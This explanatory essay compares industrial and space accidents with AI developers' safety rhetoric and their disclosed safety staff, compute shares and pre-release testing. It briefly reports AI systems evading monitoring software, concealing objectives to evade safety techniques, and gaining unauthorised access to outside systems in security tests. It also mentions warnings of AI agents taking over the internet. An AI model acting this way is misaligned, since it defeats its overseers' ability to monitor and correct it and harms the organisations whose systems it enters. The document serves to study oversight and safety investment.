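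NASA's view of foam strikes changed in a similar way. The original design did not allow for them, but shuttles kept returning safely with damaged tiles, so engineers classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within their experience. In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off and damaged a booster. NASA gave the event a lower status than earlier ones of its kind and launched the next shuttle before finding a solution. The chair of Columbia's management team later called the reasoning for that launch "lousy" in an email. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a problem's official risk classification limited the money and attention it received.

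Optimistic talk comes from leaders and is often about the future, whereas normalisation usually happens in technical meetings, among people who may be careful, follow the rules and never say anything hopeful. It could begin at an AI developer if a new model evaded its monitoring software in 1 percent of tests and the company released the model without any visible harm. The team might then accept 2 percent for the next model because the last release had gone well. Someone who compared each result with the original standard would notice the change, but a more sober chief executive might not.

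Optimistic talk and the normalisation of deviance can reinforce each other. A leader who boasts of an unbroken safety record gives engineers another reason to treat the last success as evidence of safety, and each new exception that ends well makes the boast more believable. Normalisation also resembles the way people misread near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, though those experiments covered single decisions and normalisation takes years.

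### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP's stated goal was no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment. In its 2007 final report, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the company had meanwhile sought to cut the refinery's fixed costs by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent for 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The refinery's central training staff had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The board concluded that cost-cutting, lack of investment and pressure to produce had damaged safety there.

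Low injury rates made these cuts look harmless. A refinery can prevent most falls and burns while its tanks corrode and its alarms fail, because preventing slips does little to prevent explosions. In January 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported on BP's five US refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. BP's optimism was based on a real measurement, but of the wrong risk. For the same reason, the injury studies of overconfident executives may be weak evidence about catastrophes.

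The Chemical Safety Board blamed budget cuts directly, while the Baker panel said BP had not always provided the resources needed for strong safety performance. The panel did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld those resources to save money. Even with interviews and internal documents, investigators may be unable to establish why managers left something unfunded.

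The refinery's workers had been less reassured than their managers. A consulting firm surveyed the workers shortly before the explosion and found widespread fear of a fatal accident. An AI company that publishes falling rates of rude or inaccurate answers could repeat BP's mistake if its executives took those figures as evidence about rarer and more serious dangers. Its testing staff might be the first to recognize the mistake.

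### Fukushima, the 737 MAX and Titan

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off its electricity, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had estimated internally in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the roughly 6 metres its defences were designed for. It asked an engineering society to study the question further and had not built higher defences when the tsunami came. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

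Of these cases, Fukushima offers the best evidence that public reassurances can themselves hold back safety work. In 2012 TEPCO acknowledged having worried that new protection against severe accidents could lead people living near its plants to conclude that the existing protection was inadequate, and that it could face lawsuits or have to shut reactors down. Because TEPCO had told the public that the plants were safe, it could not easily explain why they needed more protection. Reassurances can have this effect even if managers don't believe them. But TEPCO made this admission after the accident, when it was trying to show that it had learned from its mistakes, and it also had a financial reason to keep its reactors running.

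Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing did not tell pilots about the software until after the first crash. Kroll and colleagues attribute Boeing's neglect of safety work on the software to business pressure. Like NASA, Boeing used past success to justify doing less work on a system that had changed. It argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

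A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing, racing to compete with a new Airbus model, had saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the testing of the 737 MAX's electronics and 3,000 from support for test flights. Boeing's best-known reassurances came after the first crash, when the company and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the public that the aircraft was safe. In 2022 both paid penalties to settle charges that they had misled investors. Those statements could not have caused cuts made years earlier, though they may have delayed the grounding of the fleet until after the second crash.

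The submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023, killing five people, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of its operator, OceanGate. Rush had declined to have an independent body certify the experimental carbon-fibre hull. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, raised safety concerns in 2018. Rush told him that diving in the vessel was "one of the safest things I will ever do", and OceanGate dismissed him. The US Coast Guard concluded in a 2025 report that the disaster was preventable. It blamed inadequate design and inspection, and the company's use of dismissals and threats of dismissal to silence people with concerns.

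Rush risked his own life in the hull, so he probably believed much of what he said. That makes Titan the clearest example of a leader's sincere belief shaping safety decisions. But OceanGate was also short of money. A former engineering director testified that the company had asked employees to go without pay for a time, and that he thought financial stress was compromising safety. After a loud bang on a 2022 dive, which should have prompted a thorough inspection, the company left the Titan outdoors in freezing weather through its last winter. Rush also had more control over his company than any manager at NASA or BP had over theirs, so his case is better evidence about founders than about executives in general.

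### Money pressure excused by optimism

At NASA in the 1990s and at BP's Texas City refinery, the demand for savings came first. Confidence in the shuttle's maturity and in BP's injury rates then made the cuts easier to defend. The 737 MAX fits the same pattern, except that the pressure came from competition. In all three cases, a more worried leader would have faced the same shortage of money or time, but might have cut something else or cut more slowly.

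NASA's experience suggests that sober requests can achieve little when someone else controls the budget. In 2000, after finding 100 items of shuttle infrastructure that needed immediate attention, NASA sought $600 million to repair its facilities, some of which an advisory committee had called "deplorable". It received none of the money, though Congress added $25 million for one building the following year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore placed part of the responsibility on Congress and the White House.

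Even when the total budget is fixed, leaders choose how to divide it. In the 1997 financial year, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the space station. Leaders who thought the shuttle was fragile might have delayed part of the station instead. So even if optimism is only an excuse for cuts, it may affect which budget is cut when colleagues accept it. None of these investigations compared departments under the same financial pressure to see whether those with more optimistic managers lost more of their safety funding.

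### Hindsight and the organisations that do not crash

Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily give too much weight to documents that seem to point towards it. They also choose their cases by outcome. Suppose that 80 of 100 organisations have optimistic leaders, and that 5 percent of organisations suffer a disaster whatever their leaders say. Four of the five disasters would then occur under optimists, and five careful investigations could make optimism look dangerous when it has no effect.

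Feynman compared flying the space shuttle with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort about the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that the comparison works only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and each decision seemed correct.

Warnings written before an accident are better evidence, because the writers did not know the outcome. In 1989 the US Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the shuttle was 98 percent reliable, NASA had an even chance of losing one within 34 flights. In May 1995 NASA's own safety advisory panel said that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In 2000, three years before the shuttle Columbia was lost, a review team warned against "success-engendered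 safety optimism".

Other reviewers were reassuring. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration found that NASA had made its early savings mainly by becoming more efficient. In 1996 the same safety panel that had criticised the talk of maturity concluded that the new operations contract had not created unacceptable risks. Between the two accidents, 87 flights returned safely with many of the same habits in place. If the next flight had also returned safely, historians might now cite the 1990s as proof that NASA had previously been wasteful.

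A fairer test would include organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. They called these high-reliability organisations, and found that staff constantly looked for small signs of failure and that senior people deferred to whoever knew most about a problem. The opposing view, normal accident theory, is that some systems are so complex that serious accidents are inevitable even under good management.

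The board compared NASA with two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders asked for bad news and dissenting opinions, and if nobody dissented, managers had to argue the opposing case themselves. SUBSAFE, which protects submarines against flooding, rarely granted exceptions to its requirements and had a separate organisation to check compliance. SUBSAFE was also relatively immune to budget pressure, whereas the shuttle's manager had to balance cost, schedule and safety.

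These programmes differed from NASA in tone, as the critics would expect, but they differed at least as much in money and authority. Their records therefore cannot show whether asking for bad news or having a protected budget would be enough on its own. The record of the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no pressure over cost or schedule, suggests that independence matters. Launches in the Air Force programme failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, though this may be partly because the Air Force bought more proven rockets.

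Studies of organizations with good safety records have their own selection problem, because the same confidence can look like a strength or a weakness depending on when a researcher observes it. The Navy created SUBSAFE only after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. In its early years, NASA had a reputation for the best safety engineering in the world. A researcher who visited during the Moon landings might have praised the "can-do" culture that investigators later blamed for NASA's reluctance to admit that something could not be done.

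### Applying the lessons to AI developers

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety does not have to be reinvented for AI. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how parts, people and organisations interact. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so a model that passes its tests can still be part of an unsafe system. They recommend senior roles for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. Both would make bad news more likely to reach the people who decide on a release.

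Their argument covers only systems that people are already building and using. They reject the framing of AI as a disaster in itself and regard attention to hypothetical future systems as a distraction. But much of the criticism of optimistic AI leaders concerns those future systems, which have no accident record. NASA could at least compare the shuttle with 2,900 earlier rocket flights. With an AI system more capable than any so far, engineers and managers could disagree a thousandfold about the risk, and no record would show who was closer.

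*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors examine companies before something goes wrong. The auditors could see how a developer allocates computing power, read its records of safety decisions and interview its staff. Accident investigators normally get that kind of access only after people have died. Auditors who visited every leading developer would also avoid studying only the failures.

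The proposal acknowledges that AI is harder to inspect in several ways. Developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas the shuttle kept the same basic design for decades. A model can cause harm inside a company before its release, so checking products at launch is not enough. There is also no method yet for ruling out serious deception by the company.

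Auditors could still borrow Feynman's simplest method. Before a release, they could ask testing staff and executives separately how likely a specified serious failure was in the following year, and record the answers along with the safety budget. If the executives gave much lower figures, the auditors could ask what evidence they had that the testers lacked. Repeating this over many releases would show whether a wider gap between the two groups' estimates tends to precede cuts in testing, without having to wait for a disaster.

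## Measuring what AI developers say about risk

To test whether optimistic talk affects safety spending, researchers have to quantify both. If they compare many companies, they have to score every statement by the same rules, and they should set those rules before they know the outcomes. Accident investigators, by contrast, can pick out a revealing memo after the event.

### From statements to scores

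Researchers first decide which texts to include, then write a coding scheme, which lists the features to look for and explains how to count them. Ideally, at least two people apply the scheme separately and compare their answers. A language model can do the first reading if people check its work.

One simple way to score optimistic framing would be to add a point when a speaker stresses a benefit of AI, add another when the speaker presents the risks as small or manageable, and subtract one when the speaker describes a serious harm as possible.

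One hopeful statement to test the measure on is Sam Altman's prediction, in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, of a future in which "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". A more cautious statement is from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he said, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He added that the risk from current models was low.

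One coder might give Altman +1 for the benefit and Hubinger −1 for the harm. Another might give Altman +2, reasoning that someone who describes the future without mentioning danger is treating the danger as small. The second coder might also give Hubinger 0 because the remark about current models offsets the warning. The coders disagree on both scores, but both place Altman two points above Hubinger. Comparisons between statements can therefore be more reliable than the scores, as long as the same people score both statements. The coders would also need a rule on whether the head of a research team counts as a company leader.

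Simple percentages can exaggerate how well coders agree. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, had two people label sentences about AI in US companies' annual reports. The two agreed 95.5 percent of the time on whether a sentence concerned the company's reputation, and 90 percent of the time on whether it concerned legal risk. But few sentences concerned reputation, so two people who usually answered "no" would agree often by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

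κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.75 for reputation and 0.80 for legal risk, which reverses their order by raw agreement. The kappa and raw agreement figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82 percent agreement on reputation and 50 percent on legal risk.

### Essays by executives and investors

Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge used a much more detailed scheme for *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 influential executives and investors and looked for essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. Seven people had written enough to qualify, and Pérez-Urbina analysed two texts by each. Four ran AI businesses (Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google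 and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI) and three were venture capitalists (Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja). Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had published nothing eligible.

The scheme has 12 codes for pro-technology beliefs and 10 for ways of responding to concerns, and each code has a weight of 1 or 2. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences describing technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put too much emphasis on efficiency (weight 1). These occur at rates of three and two per 1,000 words, so they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. The text's adherence score is its total from all such sentences minus the points for statements that oppose the doctrine.

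Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai's 2020 article in favour of regulation leaned slightly against the doctrine, while his 2025 post about an international AI summit leaned strongly towards it. With so few authors, this is weak evidence of a trend. If each author were equally likely to move in either direction, at least five would move towards the doctrine about 23 percent of the time.

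Changes of audience may also explain some of the change in scores. Altman's score rose sharply within two months of 2024, between an opinion piece in *The Washington Post* and an essay on a personal website. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the occasion rather than the author's convictions. The selection rules make this problem worse because they favoured choosing two different kinds of text by each author. Pérez-Urbina also seems to have coded the texts alone and reports no measure of agreement between coders.

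The scheme has a more basic drawback for a study of safety spending. Acknowledging a risk counts one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical solution counts two points in favour. An executive who wrote "This model could be dangerous. We are doubling our research on how to control it" would score as more devoted to technology than one who wrote nothing about risk. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a solution that fitted the doctrine. Some of the rise in scores could come from leaders promising more technical safety work, the opposite of what critics of AI companies expect.

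### Counting the word "safety"

Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo relied more on word counts. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, they collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, covering December 2015 to July 2025. The table gives some of their yearly counts for the website.

| Word group | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
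|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 27 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 9 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The number of safety words grew almost 11-fold between 2022 and 2024, although Wilfley and her co-authors describe the increase as fivefold. The fall after 2024 is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figure covers only about seven months. At the same pace, the full year's total would have been about 550. These are raw totals, so OpenAI could have raised them by publishing more or longer articles.

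Even a perfect count of the word "safety" would not measure caution, because "We have established the new model's safety" and "We cannot yet establish the new model's safety" would each add one to the total. Part of the 2019 figure comes from repeated mentions of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI built for safety research. The website used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense of the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. The article that used "ethics" most often announced the hiring of a compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

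Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety words rose by 79 percent, but the number of news articles that OpenAI tagged "Safety" fell from 13 to 10. Some of the increase may have come from product announcements that included a paragraph on testing. Such a paragraph might describe months of careful work or only reassure customers, and counting words does not distinguish between the two.

### What companies tell investors

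Listed companies in the United States must describe the most significant risks to their business in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. False or incomplete reports can lead to fines, lawsuits and criminal charges. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The SEC repeatedly warned companies over those years to be accurate about AI, so the increase may reflect legal advice as much as growing concern.

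Many of the warnings have little to do with protecting the public. The researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found mainly legal and competitive risks. Some companies warned that they might adopt AI too slowly and fall behind their rivals. Counting every mention of risk as caution would misclassify these warnings, which are reasons to adopt AI faster. The largest technology companies often attributed wider harms to misuse by other people. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or help build weapons.

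Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond legal filings to other public documents, including companies' AI policies. They collected 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. A language model judged whether each relevant passage acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI, and people checked the results for every company. The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition could lead developers to release unsafe systems. The sample does not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers chose it.

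A company's leaders may worry about a risk but not mention it, perhaps on their lawyers' advice. A company can also acknowledge a risk without doing anything about it. Saeri and colleagues hoped to match each risk with the company's efforts to reduce it, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company offering shares to the public for the first time has to attract investors and warn them in the same document. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the risk section, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the risk section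 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400 words, so length is a poor guide to how much danger a company's products pose to the public.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary problem. Mills instead calls the filing "an unusually candid warning".

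Anthropic's wording supports Mowshowitz on existential risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization". Reporting a concern commits the company to less than Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe". None of the passages that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote gives a probability, although Amodei has given one in public. Anthropic also tends to describe harm by its effect on the company. For instance, it expects a greater chance of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" if safety measures fall behind the technology.

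Mowshowitz is less convincing on misalignment. Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also says that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. Some of its plainest sentences are in the active voice, such as "our models write a large and growing share of our code".

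Mowshowitz and Mills may disagree because they compare the filing with different things. Mills compares it with other companies' prospectuses, none of which had gone so far. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, seems to compare it with what the company's own people say elsewhere. Coders would need to choose one of these standards before calling the filing hopeful or cautious.

Legal liability helps explain the mixture. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company omits, so lawyers have reason to include even remote ones, but the rules concern harm to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. About six weeks before the filing, journalists in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting the risk factor that the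 lawyers might write about the end of civilisation. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the filing but still complained of "comical understatements".

Some sober-sounding warnings to investors could even discourage safety work. The Straits Times (2026), describing an earlier draft of the filing in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. To a shareholder, this means that money spent on safety may not pay off.

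### One company, several audiences

Anthropic's leaders and staff addressed several audiences in September and October 2026, and their tone varied widely.

| Speaker and audience | Message | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, to the public | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Ortutay |
| Hubinger, to the public | The chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10 percent | City AM |
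| The company, answering critics | It tests for dangerous capabilities and has a policy on when to slow down | City AM |
| The founders, in a letter to investors | Anthropic exists largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers | Ortutay |
| The company, in its risk factors | AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks | Nolan |

A researcher would rate Anthropic as fairly hopeful using only the reply to critics, but as alarmed using only Amodei's warning. The company is unlikely to have changed its safety budget each time it addressed a new audience.

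Mixing audiences can also create a trend where none exists. Suppose a company's essays always score +4 and its legal filings always score −2. If it publishes three essays and no filings one year, its average is +4. If it publishes three of each the next year, its average falls to +1, although neither type of document has changed in tone. Researchers can avoid this by comparing essays only with earlier essays, and filings only with earlier filings.

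### What leaders tell their staff

No public collection contains what the leaders of AI developers tell their employees in meetings, memos and chat messages. These internal statements may affect spending more directly than public ones. Leaked memos and emails released in lawsuits provide a little of this material, but people tend to leak the most embarrassing or dramatic messages.

An independent auditor could score the transcript of every company-wide meeting and publish only the scores, to protect commercial secrets. But leaders who knew about the scoring might choose their words for the auditor. Zohar and Polachek's method of phoning workers would be harder to manipulate. Each month, researchers could ask a random sample of employees at several developers how important safety and speed had seemed in their latest conversation with their manager. If the answers changed before the testing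 budget did, and public statements stayed the same, that would be evidence of an effect that no study of published texts could detect.

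## What AI developers disclose about safety staff, computing power and testing

Comparing AI executives' speeches with their companies' safety investment requires figures for that investment. Developers publish few such figures, and most describe one company at one point in time.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the widest set of survey answers from AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies, five of which answered its survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The institute also grades the companies, but the survey answers are more useful than the grades for measuring safety investment. The main weakness of the answers is that they are self-reported.

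### Safety staff

The survey asked companies to list the teams that work mainly on technical safety research and say roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers each had. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as filters against harmful requests. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects. Anthropic named four research areas and said there were more, while Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. Lists of teams are a poor guide to staff numbers, because a team could have three people or fifty.

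Older figures are also incomplete. In August 2024 Rohin Shah and two colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their team working on the safety of highly advanced AI had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and 37 percent so far in 2024. That is about 90 percent in total, but they didn't give the team's size. In the same month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that the company's staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's estimate, covers only one kind of safety work, and is more than two years old. Estimates with no named source can't replace the missing figures, because nobody can check which jobs they include.

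The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer the survey. A company that publishes little could have a team that outsiders cannot see, though it would have good reason to mention a large one.

Even an exact headcount can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a developer publishes these figures.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 4,000 |
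| Technical staff | 500 | 1,200 |
| Safety staff | 60 | 150 |
| Major releases a year | 3 | 10 |

The safety team has grown by 150 percent. Its share of all staff has fallen from 6 to 3.75 percent, mostly because the company hired so many people in sales and support. Its share of technical staff has risen slightly, from 12 to 12.5 percent. But there are now 15 safety staff for each major release, down from 20.

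The best measure depends on the claim being tested. The share of technical staff who work on safety suits critics' claim that hopeful leaders steer researchers away from safety, while staff per release is better for testing the claim that those leaders rush the tests. Researchers should choose a measure before they see the figures, because two of these four measures favour the company and two favour its critics.

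### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over those four years.

The words "to date" fixed the amount, so the pledge did not cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power and its total then tripled every year. If the team received 20 units permanently, its share of the total would be 20 percent at the start, 6.7 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. OpenAI could also defend spreading the 20 units over the four years as keeping its promise. At five units a year, the team's share would start at 5 percent and fall below 0.2 percent after three years.

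In May 2024, just after OpenAI closed the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that it was never clear how the company would calculate the 20 percent. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute their account. The four years run until July 2027, so a low share in the first ten months did not by itself break the pledge.

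The announcement was optimistic, since it set a four-year deadline for an unsolved problem, and it promised substantial resources. A study that counted promises as spending would therefore have found optimism and safety investment rising together in 2023. If *Fortune*'s sources are right, most of those resources were never provided.

### Anthropic's computing power

Anthropic had to disclose more than its rivals when it offered shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. By Gan's reading of the accounts, at most 27 percent of that spending went to serving paying customers, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. The rest, at least 73 percent, went to research, model development, free users and Anthropic's own employees.

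Some of that 73 percent went to safety work, but the accounts don't separate it. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The minimum share not used to serve paying customers rose from 62 to 73 percent between 2025 and early 2026, but this could have been due to more safety research, a larger training run or many new free users. Anthropic's total research and development spending, which R&D World puts at $9.74 billion for the half-year, doesn't show safety spending separately either.

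Anthropic has published a separate estimate for safety work, which used about 6 percent of the computing power the company devoted to AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that developers regularly measure how they divide their computing power.

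If 73 percent of the $8.9 billion counts as research, and 6 percent of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $390 million on computing power for safety in six months, or 4.4 percent of its computing bill. The true figure could be lower, because free users account for some of the 73 percent, or higher, because 73 percent is a minimum. This rough estimate leaves out salaries and payments to outside testers.

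The calculation assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it. Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels to identify safety work that week. A single training run could also distort the result. If safety researchers use 6 of 100 units of computing power and training a new model then takes another 50, their share falls to 4 percent even though they still use the same amount.

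Data from one week also cannot show a trend, and the trend matters most for the critics' claim. According to Gan, Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. The 6 percent figure for July is consistent with safety spending having also quadrupled, which would have kept its share constant, or having only doubled, which would have halved its share.

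It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's 6 percent is low, because the available comparisons measure different things. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of a fixed stock of computing power. Anthropic's figure is a share of its research computing in one week. Computing power may also understate safety work, since people who read test results or write release policies need few chips.

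Anthropic's leaders were among the most openly worried in the industry when the company published this estimate. If a more hopeful rival disclosed 3 percent by the same method, that would give some support to the weak form of the critics' claim, while 10 percent would be a counterexample. No rival seems to have disclosed a comparable figure. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures, which would at least make its own estimate easier to trust.

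### Outside estimates and audited disclosures

Outsiders can estimate other developers' computing power, but so far only in broad categories. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, explains how the group estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research and for inference (running finished models). The research category includes safety research. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The share OpenAI spent on safety could have risen or fallen over the same period.

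Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The reports are meant to make it possible to slow AI development, but they would also give researchers a measure of safety investment. Auditors would need to establish that the computers they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others. If a developer reported using 6 of its 100 units of computing power for safety, but had another 50 unreported units doing capability research, the true safety share would be 4 percent.

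Auditors would also need a standard definition of a company's safety share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example disclosure with invented figures, in which research on capabilities takes 64 percent of the company's computing power, other research takes 4 percent, and classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful use, take another 4 percent. If all the other research concerns safety, the company could report a safety share of 4 percent of its total computing power, 8 percent if it includes the classifiers, or about 6 percent if it counts only the computing power used for research. Anthropic's estimate is a share of research computing, so comparing it with a rival's share of total computing power would make Anthropic look better than it should.

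### Testing before release

The clearest reported fall in safety effort at any developer is in testing time. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to examine a later model, o3. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that the longest continuous access it gave an outside tester was more than two weeks. This means between two and three weeks, because the next option on the form was more than three. OpenAI's detailed answers about outside testing concern GPT-5.5. The three figures do not form a trend because the first covers the whole programme for one model, the second covers some of the people who tested another, and the third covers the outside tester with the longest access. A useful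 series would record the same quantity for every release, such as the number of days between the first test of a nearly finished model and its launch.

Companies were more willing to name their outside testers than to count their staff.

| Company | Outside testers named in the survey |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US and UK governments' AI testing institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI |
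| Anthropic | The UK institute, with a reference to its published reports for others |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design |
| Z.ai | None |

Meta lists the most firms, but four of the eight helped with biological risks in ways that included designing experiments and interpreting results. A researcher who counted testers might also blame a developer for using few when too few were available. OpenAI reported that METR, an independent evaluator, chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

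Testers also vary in independence. OpenAI identified only the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to the company. It also keeps the final say over what its published safety reports include. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payments do not depend on their conclusions.

Counting days before launch also leaves out use inside the company. OpenAI completed its outside safety tests only after many of its own teams had started using the model.

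Companies sometimes change a model after testing it. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model.

A company may skip a safety test for reasons other than saving time or money. OpenAI did not train GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks, a test that shows what a determined criminal might achieve with full control of a model. OpenAI argued that outsiders cannot retrain GPT-5.5 this way because the company keeps the model on its own computers. It had run the test on gpt-oss, which anyone can download and alter.

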